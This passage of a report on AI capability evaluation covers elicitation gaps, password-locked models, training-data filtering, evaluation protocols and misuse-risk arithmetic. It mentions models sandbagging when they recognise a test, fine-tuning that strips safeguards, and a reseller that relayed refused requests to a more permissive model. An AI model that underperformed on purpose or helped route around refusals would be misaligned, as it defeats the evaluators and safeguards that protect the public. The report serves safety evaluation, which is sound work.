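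Another urgent recommendation was to state what the study assumed about a low-resource actor's computing power, machine-learning expertise and access to data. OpenAI responded with the description of the adversary in its paper. METR counts this as done, although an actor with a seven-figure budget is hardly low-resource. The description still lets outsiders see which adversaries the test covers. If this well-funded adversary cannot reach a threshold, a weaker one working with the same model shouldn't be able to either.

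OpenAI did not fully meet METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. An outsider can therefore check who the adversary was and what the fine-tuned model scored, but not which score would have stopped the release. METR suggests that developers who need to revise their thresholds could show them to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

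OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table shows eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, none of one on mitigation and one of three on other information. OpenAI may have counted the recommendation on threshold criteria as adopted, which METR classes as only partially addressed. The difference hardly matters, because METR agrees that OpenAI at least partially addressed all six urgent items.

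The review left out actors with more resources than OpenAI's adversary, a potentially important case that METR notes it was not asked to consider. One example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Even if the start-up intended no harm, anyone could download its model, including a novice adversary who could not have paid for the training.

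An actor profile that covers only the adversary's own money and skill will miss the models that other people have already improved and released. In the notation used earlier, E(a) should include these models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to consider a range of possible descendants of a model instead of only the version they release. A developer can't test every future descendant, but it could model a well-funded company that trains for scientific skill. Such a company would probably be stronger than the adversary OpenAI modelled.

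Well-meaning people can also remove safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. In guidance reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks, which would suit an adversary who wants a capable model that doesn't refuse.

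### Recovering an ability known to be present

Nobody knows the maximum capability of gpt-oss, so nobody can say how much of it OpenAI's fine-tuning reached. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability of known size and then trying to recover it.

The researchers trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password was the known maximum. They then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and compared the new score with that maximum. Any shortfall was the elicitation gap, which evaluators normally cannot measure. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code.

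On tasks that called for long answers, training on a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on one subject could unlock another that had a different password.

Poor examples worked less well, no matter how many Greenblatt and colleagues used. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed well below its own maximum. They say this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier version of Claude. The same problem could arise whenever a model has more knowledge than the people or models that write its training examples.

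Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because it needs only a way to recognise good answers. In the experiments it often recovered most of the hidden ability, but only if the locked model already succeeded some of the time. It did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that almost never found a correct solution, so there were very few successes for training to reward.

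That failure is relevant to the cyber ranges in OpenAI's study. When a model scores 0% on a task, reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce, so training directly on the ranges might have failed even if the model had the necessary skills. An adversary would face the same difficulty, but could get round it with hints, easier versions of the task or recordings of experts at work.

Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these. Greenblatt and colleagues hid most of theirs with a simple rule added at the end of training. In a separate test on a toy task, they built the lock in from the start, and recovery took two to four times as much data. They also warn that the abilities may have been easier to recover because they had trained the models to be good at the hidden tasks beforehand. Casper and colleagues cite a later study of this kind, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter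 and colleagues, 2025), among those in which fine-tuning or other changes brought out harmful behaviour or capabilities.

The experiments are good evidence that a little fine-tuning can reveal an ability that ordinary prompting misses, if the evaluator has good examples. They don't show that a model that still fails after fine-tuning lacks the ability. They also don't measure what a large training run could teach a model that never had the ability.

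### Leaving less to recover

If fine-tuning mostly recovers what a model has already learned, a developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set and 9% of those in a shorter final stage. The filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

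The researchers then acted as the adversary and fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times what the defences applied after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. The same text quickly undid a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Filtering might therefore help protect against accidental loss of safeguards as well as deliberate attacks.

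This adversary had a much smaller budget than OpenAI's. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. Wei and colleagues' estimate for a slightly older chip implies a rate of up to $4.50 per chip-hour, which puts each attack at about $150. The models were also much smaller than gpt-oss, so the costs are not directly comparable, but an adversary with a million dollars could clearly train for far longer and on far more text. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering makes the missing knowledge more expensive to restore, but they did not show how much a well-funded group would have to spend.

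An adversary can also supply the knowledge in the prompt, which takes much less effort than fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage. An adversary could supply such passages by connecting a model to a search tool. The researchers point out that the uplift might then be small, because a person with the search tool could find the passage without the model. It could be larger for someone who finds the passage but cannot understand it.

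The tests covered factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or troubleshoot laboratory work. They were mostly multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark, on which always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed many of the questions that a model could guess and added a harder format. A low score on the stricter versions is fairly convincing evidence that a model lacks the facts, but a biology threshold also depends on how much practical help the model can give.

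OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the training sets. After removing refusals from both models, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. This comparison is weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways. The treatment was also different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and a model that sees half as much biology may still learn most of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend heavily on how developers do it. They think filtering is more durable when developers remove whole scientific domains than when they try to remove a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness.

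A filtered model therefore needs a fine-tuning test as much as an ordinary one does. The adversary in that test should be able to give the model documents and search tools, because the easiest attack may involve little training.

### What open-weight developers report

Few developers appear to have published such tests. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. They found tests of tampering only in the documentation for gpt-oss. The other developers may have run unpublished tests, as Casper and colleagues note, but outsiders cannot rely on results they have not seen.

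The American company Thinking Machines Lab released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports that the company tested them with its own evaluations, red-teaming by four outside organisations, and "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities". One of the four organisations, FAR.AI, tried to bring out dangerous capabilities in CBRN and cybersecurity. The company concluded from all this evidence that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed.

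Like OpenAI's, this conclusion is about marginal risk. Thinking Machines Lab says that a release is not safe merely because it doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. This partly covers a factor that Wallace and colleagues left out, since an adversary needs less elicitation skill when a model is easy to customise.

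By contrast, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticises DeepSeek for skipping safety testing of its V3.2 model. Transformer thinks the model is probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argues that developers need to know before release whether a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Outsiders can fine-tune and test a model once it is public, but adversaries also have access to it by then.

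Expectations are becoming stricter. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. It also calls for audits with full access to the weights and tests of other changes an adversary might make, such as merging two models or editing one directly. According to Casper and colleagues, no existing toolkit covers all of these methods, and exhaustive testing would cost too much because even a standard fine-tuning attack has many settings that affect the result. A model that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another, so a developer that reports only "adversarial fine-tuning" leaves out most of what a reader needs. The report should at least give the budget, the methods, and separate scores for the released model, the version without refusals and the version with added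 training.

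## Deciding how much elicitation is enough

Even when a developer reports all of those scores, readers can't tell whether another month of work would have raised them. When gpt-oss scored 0% on the practice networks, it may have lacked the skills, or OpenAI's researchers may not have found a way to bring them out.

A success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model solves a task without cheating and the scoring is correct, it can do that task. A failure may only show that the evaluators chose a poor prompt or scaffold, or too small a token budget. In the notation used earlier, evaluators try only some of the methods in E(a), so measured performance is a lower bound on what the adversary could reach.

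Repeating the same test doesn't close the elicitation gap. If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, evaluators can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 10%, but this bound applies only to the elicitation method they used. A model might also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, and ordinary elicitation may not reveal this.

Scores can also be too high. The model may have seen the answers in training, or the evaluators may have kept a result that was partly luck. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 40 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 65% on average. Evaluators can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

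### METR's guidelines

METR (2024) published an example procedure for estimating which capabilities a moderate amount of further elicitation would reveal in a model, without requiring evaluators to do all of that elicitation. METR wrote it with autonomous agents in mind, but much of it suits other tests.

Evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it the best scaffold available, and choose the strongest version if they have several. Then they run it on a development set, a group of tasks they are free to study and tune against, and sort its failures into three types.

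| Type of failure | Meaning | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix would work on almost any task | Refusing; receiving instructions that a bug has cut short | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task might cause trouble on others | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Treat it as spurious, or leave it if a reasonable fix on the development set didn't carry over |
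| Real | There is no obvious fix | Reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it, after a good-faith attempt to fix it on the development set |

The evaluators keep working on the development set until they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after the five most important. They run the held-back test set only after that.

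How evaluators sort the failures can change the result. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks, and of its 60 failures, 15 are spurious, 10 are tradeoffs and 35 are real. Its score is 40% if the evaluators change nothing, 55% if they count the spurious failures as successes, and 65% if they also count the tradeoffs. Fixing and rerunning the tasks takes longer than counting failures as successes, but it is more accurate because a model that stops refusing may still get the answer wrong. In the overview of its evaluation resources, METR acknowledges that misclassified failures could make the estimate too high or too low.

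METR asks for a written explanation of every failed test run, so that an outside reviewer can use the transcripts to check how the failures were sorted. This takes a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a systematic review of 6,390 transcripts found quality problems such as refusals and faulty tool use.

If the model does much better on the development set than on the test set, evaluators may have tuned it too closely to the tasks they could see. If it often fails easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. The total score should not fall when evaluators exclude or rerun faulty attempts, because a developer could use that discretion to make a model look weaker. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a model with a known hidden ability, such as the password-locked models from Greenblatt and colleagues'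 experiments.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. They don't have to prove that no such improvement exists, and METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces large gains within a week. In an accompanying evaluation protocol, METR (2024) asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Ideally, another team would later try this.

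METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the elicitation within a month, but evaluators often have less time. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models, a little work on the scaffold raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' capabilities in the time it had access to them.

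### What elicitation added to GPT-4

METR (2024) also tried to measure how large the elicitation gap might be. It studied OpenAI's early GPT-4 models using 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, server repair and general research questions, none of which it had used to develop its agents.

The GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI had pre-trained but not yet taught to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks (plus or minus 2 points). With the same simple scaffold, the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (plus or minus 6). METR gives the difference as 26 points, presumably because of rounding. METR's strongest agent gained about as much when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

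METR then tried to improve on the 30%. It added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. It also had the agent propose eight actions at each step and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best one. The final agent solved 38% of the tasks, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. Glazunov and Brand got much larger gains from their scaffold, perhaps because the models in Meta's original test had no tools, whereas METR's simplest agent could already run commands and code. The largest gains may therefore come from basic steps that a careful evaluator would take anyway. These steps are also easy to get wrong. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse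 than METR's simple one with the same model.

The exact figures are a poor guide to how much elicitation would add today. METR spent only a day or two improving its prompts for the raw model, so 5% may be too low. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and full access to the weights might have produced a larger final gain. Some of the tasks had also been selected because similar agents could solve a few of them, which may have exaggerated the differences. METR's agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but the newer models AISI tested on hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million.

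### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 8 points on one test may represent more progress than a gain of 20 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put such gains on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

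The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model whose score is measured with the enhancement, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it.

One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked reasoning for the model to imitate. Google had trained several sizes of its PaLM model on the same 780 billion tokens, so the training compute for each was roughly proportional to its number of parameters. On two sets of mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model's performance more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore at least 540/62, or about 9. The prompting needed no extra training, but generating each answer took up to ten times as much compute.

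Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20, but the gains depended heavily on the task. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, showed a gain of more than 20 on mathematics and factual knowledge but no significant improvement in translation. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but no gain on many other language tests.

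Fine-tuning for these enhancements typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so fine-tuning a model of that size would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000. The running cost per answer ranged from unchanged to about 200 times the original. None of these figures includes staff time, which may be the larger expense for an adversary without elicitation skill.

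The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, and they have little confidence in any single figure. Chain-of-thought prompting also gave smaller gains in a later family of models. A more serious problem for dangerous-capability tests is that the measure is undefined when a model cannot do the task at all without the enhancement. A model with no tools cannot take over a practice network no matter how much compute went into training it, so no value of C′ exists.

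Evaluators can still use the measure to choose a safety margin. Suppose that, across a developer's smaller models, the score on a test rises by 6.5 percentage points each time training compute doubles. A fivefold gain is about 2.3 doublings, or 15 points, and a twentyfold gain is about 4.3 doublings, or 28 points. The margin should cover only enhancements that the evaluators have not already used. If they gave the model chain-of-thought prompts and a browser, adding their full benefit to the margin would count the same gains twice.

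### AISI's protocol and the international guidance

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced a common checklist for its own teams because elicitation methods were inconsistent and rarely transferred well between models and tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats elicitation as an experiment. Before testing a new method, researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot. They keep test data out of the material they tune on. They report both failures and successes in a standard format so that colleagues don't repeat unsuccessful work.

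The checklist also covers the practical skill of elicitation, such as fixing obvious failures, providing suitable tools and trying every prompting technique that could help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms and set up a working group to develop them. AISI wants elicitation experiments to reflect how malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, domain skill and computing power. Experiments could then show both how large an improvement is and which actors could use it.

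The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, later developed some of these ideas. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to divide their test items into three groups: two to five items for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should also record all the settings they tried, why they discarded any of them, and how each change affected the results.

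The split can leave very few items for the final score. From a set of 100, evaluators might explore with 3, tune on 75 and test on 22. If the model solves 11 of the 22, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 71%, which is too wide to tell whether the model is above or below a threshold of 50%. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says evaluators with a very large set need not use most of it for tuning.

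This guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It does not cover human uplift trials or tests of agents, though many of its practices also apply to agents. METR's older procedure is therefore still more useful for deciding what to do when an agent fails because of its scaffold.

### When to stop

Evaluators can stop when further elicitation improves the score little, when they have used as many resources as the adversary could, or when the score comes within a safety margin of the threshold. These three rules can lead to different decisions about the same model.

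Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold of 50% on a group of tasks. The invented figures below show how the score rises with spending on elicitation. Better prompts and more attempts produce the early gains, and fine-tuning becomes affordable at $16,000.

| Spending | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 | $32,000 | $64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 29% | 36% | 38% | 47% | 58% | 60% |

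The adversary in the actor profile has $16,000 to spend. The safety margin is 15 points, based on the fivefold gain in the earlier example, so the developer will act if the score reaches 35%.

| Stopping rule | Spending when testing stops | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains level off (doubling the spending adds less than 3 points) | $8,000 | 38% | Below the threshold |
| The actor's budget runs out | $16,000 | 47% | Below the threshold |
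| The score comes within the safety margin | $4,000 | 36% | Treat as having reached the threshold |

A score that levels off is weak evidence that elicitation is sufficient unless the evaluators have tried several kinds of methods. Here they stopped just before trying fine-tuning, which would have raised the score by 9 points. Evaluators can also stop too early when two methods work only in combination, as the scaffold and the repeated attempts did in Glazunov and Brand's memory corruption tests. The case for stopping is stronger if an outside team then tries different methods and cannot improve the score.

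The budget rule fits an actor profile best, and it resembles the EU Code's requirement to match the elicitation capabilities of realistic misuse actors. But matching the adversary's budget is not enough if the adversary would use it more skilfully. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the evaluator's task as replacing the real user with a "bounding adversary" who is at least as dangerous. The evaluator stands in for someone who would build a scaffold for a harmful task, so a testing team that knows less about scaffolds than that person cannot fill the role.

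A score of 47% is also too close to 50% to be confident that the true rate is lower than 50%. With 100 test tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 57%. Under METR's protocol, a developer who needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold should then run more tests or treat the model as above it.

The margin rule gives the most cautious decision for the least money, but it needs a minimum amount of elicitation. Otherwise a developer could spend $1,000, add the 15-point margin to a score of 20% and declare the model safe at 35%. Even after $8,000 of work, when the score is 38%, adding the margin gives only 53%, and the score eventually reaches 60%.

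The rules work better together. Evaluators can test up to the actor's budget, or estimate the rest of the curve if the budget is too large to test in full, and then add a margin for statistical error and for methods they missed. Whether the curve has levelled off can help them decide how large the margin should be.

### Methods and prices that appear after the test

In the invented example, the adversary scores 47% with $16,000. If the cost of computing halved, the same money would buy what used to cost $32,000, and the score would rise to 58%. The model would then cross the threshold, although neither it nor the adversary had changed.

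New methods can have the same effect. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have in many cases brought out latent capabilities in a model, sometimes long after its release. A profile should therefore state how long the adversary will have access to the model and how long the project will take.

Under METR's protocol, developers adjust a measured score before comparing it with a threshold. The adjustment accounts for what might happen after the decision, such as several more months of elicitation or, for an open-weight model, fine-tuning by other people. Developers can estimate it by running the same test on smaller or weaker models and projecting the trend, which *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends at least for crucial or cheap tests. AISI also thinks elicitation experiments could help forecast what later models will do.

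Such forecasts are still uncertain. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, which builds on the work of Davidson and colleagues, warns that it contains a lot of guesswork. Developers could test their forecasts by applying today's methods to a model from a year ago. If its score rises by 12 points, a margin of 5 points for the following year would look too small. This check would measure only existing methods, but it would give developers a recent observation to use instead of a guess.

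Retesting reduces the need to forecast. A developer that hosts its own model can repeat the evaluation when prices fall or a better scaffold appears, and add safeguards if the result has changed. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so the original margin has to cover all the years people may use the model.

METR expects that the right response to an early warning will often be to pause and build better evaluations. It warns that developers may then face intense pressure to design those evaluations to produce the result they want, and it recommends scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public.

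### Declaring and justifying the assumptions

Every conclusion that a model is below a threshold depends on the assumption that the elicitation was good enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should make developers state and defend such assumptions. Others they list are that the developer has considered all the important threats and that the harmless test tasks are valid stand-ins for the dangerous ones. They want development to halt if a test shows unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot adequately justify its assumptions.

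Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also say that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. Read strictly, their proposal might therefore require developers to stop work on models that have shown no sign of danger. METR asks for less, since its evaluators only have to declare that they know of no easy improvement. That declaration is practical, but an unskilled team could make it honestly. It is much more informative if outsiders can see what the team tried.

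Published reports often make this impossible. McFadyen and colleagues found that many omit the token budget or the number of attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says that model reports often contain too little information for outsiders to judge how rigorous the chemical and biological evaluations were. It proposes 28 reporting criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade a published report. A developer could still get a good grade for clearly reporting a test that elicited the model poorly, but readers would be able to see the weakness.

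Developers can also preregister their evaluations, which the International Network counts as best practice. It recommends that evaluators agree on the experiments and the draft format of the results before they start work with the model. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a general protocol for preregistration. A developer could preregister its stopping rule along with the actor profile, so that it couldn't stop testing just before the score reached the threshold.

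One objection is cost. METR designed its full protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, and describes the elicitation as labour-intensive. Companies that train frontier models can afford this, but many outside evaluators can't. The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritise. But cost is a much better reason to do less elicitation than to report less. Evaluators already know how many attempts they made and how many tokens they used, and modern testing software can record most settings automatically.

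A more serious concern is that a full record of elicitation might include hazardous details, such as the prompt that got past a model's refusals or the training data that made it better at biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details privately with selected organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. It argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

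A developer can safely publish most of what readers need to judge how much elicitation it did. This includes the budget, the number of configurations it tried, the gain from each of the last few rounds of work and the share of failures it considered fixable. It could give the prompts, transcripts and training data only to reviewers with suitable security, who could check whether it had tried the right things.

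## Choosing which population defines the danger

A detailed account of elicitation lets readers judge how well a test represented one adversary. But a released model is available to many kinds of adversary, so the developer has to decide whose results should determine its safeguards. Results for the typical user, the expert and the adversary with the best elicitation can lead to different decisions about the same model.

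One way to compare them is to add up the harm that each group might cause. Risk analysts in industries such as nuclear power multiply how often a dangerous chain of events begins, how likely it is to run its course and how much harm it does. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply the same product to AI. In the notation used earlier, the risk that a model adds through misuse is:

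Added risk = Σ N(a) × [p(a, e) − p₀(a)] × H(a)

N(a) is the number of actors of type a who try to cause harm in a given period, such as a year, and H(a) is the average harm when one succeeds. The part in brackets is the uplift. Σ sums the product over all types of actor.

### Three groups in an invented example

Suppose that in one year 10,000 novices, 50 experts and three state teams each make one attempt at a harmful project. All the figures and the units of harm are invented.

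| Group | Number who try | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Experts | 50 | 5% | 7% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| State teams | 3 | 60% | 62% | 0.06 | 100 | 6 |

Novices account for most of the extra successes, but experts account for 10 of the 19 units of added harm. Which group appears to gain more also depends on how uplift is reported. The model quadruples a novice's chance of success and multiplies an expert's by only 1.4, but the expert gains about 67 times as many percentage points.

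Small changes to the assumptions would change the ranking. If a novice's success did four units of harm instead of one, novices would come first with 12 units. If there were six state teams instead of three, state teams would come first.

No practical trial could measure the novices' rates directly. A trial would need more than 40,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.04%, according to the standard sample-size formula. That is far more than any study Paskov and colleagues discussed had. Evaluators therefore have to infer such small rates from easier tasks, and an error too small to notice in a trial becomes large when they multiply it by 10,000.

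The formula also treats the number of actors as fixed, but a useful model may attract more of them. If the number of novices doubled to 20,000, each with a 0.04% chance, they would succeed eight times instead of once. That is seven extra successes, compared with three if the number of novices stayed the same. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI might both give more people a reason to attack and let each of them attack faster.

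### What each assumption leaves out

One advantage of the typical-user assumption is that an average is the right figure to use in this sum. Suppose 9,900 of the novices gain nothing from the model, while 100 persistent ones reach a 3% success rate. The whole group would succeed about four times, the same as if each of the 10,000 had a 0.04% chance.

But trials average over volunteers, when the average should be over people trying to cause harm. Even if 1% of volunteers were as persistent as those 100 novices, a trial that gave the model to 150 people would have about a one-in-five chance of including no one that persistent. The typical-user figure is therefore most useful for harms that need no persistence, such as bad medical advice. For deliberate misuse, it probably underestimates what persistent attackers could do.

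The expert assumption makes sense if skilled people cause far more harm per success, or if novices almost never finish. In the example, experts rank first only because each of their successes does ten times as much harm as a novice's. An evaluator who tested experts alone would count only 10 of the 19 units, missing 6 from state teams and 3 from novices, and would miss more if novices got better tools.

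The main argument for the best-elicited assumption is that they will get better tools, because other people will build and share them.

### Elicitation can be copied

Someone who builds a good scaffold, or trains a model to stop refusing, can publish the result, and thousands of people can then use it without knowing how it works. Laboratory skill spreads much more slowly, because each person has to practise.

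Suppose one skilled person shares a tool that raises the novices' chance of success from 0.04% to 0.1% without making them more skilled. Compared with having no model, the novices achieve nine extra successes instead of three. Their added harm triples to 9 units, almost level with the experts' 10.

This calculation assumes that every novice finds the tool and can use it. If only a third did, and the rest stayed at 0.04%, there would be five extra successes. It also assumes that the tool helps nobody else. If it raised the experts' chance of success from 7% to 10%, their added harm would increase from 10 units to 25, well above the novices'. Copying is therefore a good reason to test with strong elicitation, but it doesn't show that novices are the group to worry about.

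There is some evidence that elicitation spreads this way. Casper and colleagues found that people already share thousands of open-weight models altered to remove safeguards. Scaffolds have been harder to reuse. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that building AI agents often required custom scaffolding and great skill. They expected more attackers to adopt agents if that obstacle disappeared.

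One reseller has also sold this kind of help as a service. According to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*, it gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Its operators had built a system that automatically sent any request Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model, so the customers didn't need to know how to get around a refusal. The case supports the copying argument, but it involved only dozens of customers, many of them virologists.

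In biology, a novice with a copied tool still has to do the laboratory work. A better scaffold might have given participants in the wet-lab trial more accurate instructions, but it would not have given them practice at growing cells. The copying argument is much stronger for cyberattacks, where the tool may do most of the work.

### Does the best-elicited novice exist?

OpenAI pairs a novice's domain skill with expert elicitation for its High threshold in biology. One objection is that almost nobody fits this combination. A person who can build an excellent scaffold for a biological task has probably learned some biology, and most people who know no biology can't build the scaffold. If so, the test overstates the risk, and the developer may restrict biologists and security workers needlessly.

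The size of the overstatement depends on how the developer uses the result. Suppose the best-elicited novice has a 1% chance of success. Applying that rate to all 10,000 novices gives 99 extra successes. If only 20 of them have the necessary elicitation skill and the others stay at 0.04%, there are about 3.2 extra successes, so the developer would have overestimated the novices' contribution about thirtyfold.

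Defenders of the assumption reply that it is meant as an upper bound, which is a good answer when the bound is low. If the best-elicited novice reached only 0.05%, there could be at most four extra successes even if every novice had expert help with elicitation. The developer could stop there, without estimating how many novices have which skills. A high bound shows only that the developer can't rule out serious harm this way. The developer should then find out how many people could realistically get that level of elicitation.

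It is also an upper bound only if the testers matched the adversary's best methods, and it doesn't bound what an expert could do with the same tools.

Some people have much more elicitation skill than domain skill. In RAND's red-team study, the highest-scoring plan came from a team that was good at jailbreaking and had no biologist. In a case from Yemen, according to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, Anthropic found a group using Claude Code in place of guidance, navigation and control engineers to write software for rockets and missiles. The two cases make this combination of skills plausible, but neither shows that it succeeds. RAND's team only wrote a plan. The group in the Yemen case test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and the software may or may not have been the reason.

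The objection is weakest when tools are easy to share, because one person can supply the elicitation skill and another the intent. It is stronger for a well-defended hosted model, where a jailbreak may stop working within days and each user needs the skill to find a new one.

### Access, domain and baseline

A developer that hosts its own model can start with the adversaries who could get past its current safeguards, watch how people use the model, and tighten access if its estimate of the danger proves too low. But revoking access does not always keep adversaries out. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic banned the reseller's accounts and worked with partners to take down its relay, but the operator was back within days under new identities. Within weeks, Claude was helping to continue research on a virus that had first triggered Anthropic's filters.

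For open-weight models, the adversary who can elicit the most capability from the model is the better default, because the developer can't tighten access after release and has to allow for tools that other people may build over several years.

Restricting a hosted model may only delay novices' access to a dangerous capability. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Even if the same capability will be freely available by then, a developer's safeguards can still prevent harm in the meantime.

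Automated tools help novices more in cybersecurity than in biology. On that basis alone, evaluators should give more weight to novices in cyber tests and, in biology tests, to partly trained people, such as a scientist who lacks one of the skills a project requires.

Harm per success supports the opposite conclusion. A novice hacker will often attack a small business, while a state team may attack a power grid, so the harm weights in the example are reasonable for cyberattacks. But a virus that spreads from person to person could do much the same harm whoever released it. If every success in the example did 100 units of harm, novices would add 300 units, experts 100 and state teams 6. So in biology, even a tiny uplift for a large group could matter more than anything experts gain, and trials with 150 people are far too small to rule out such an uplift.

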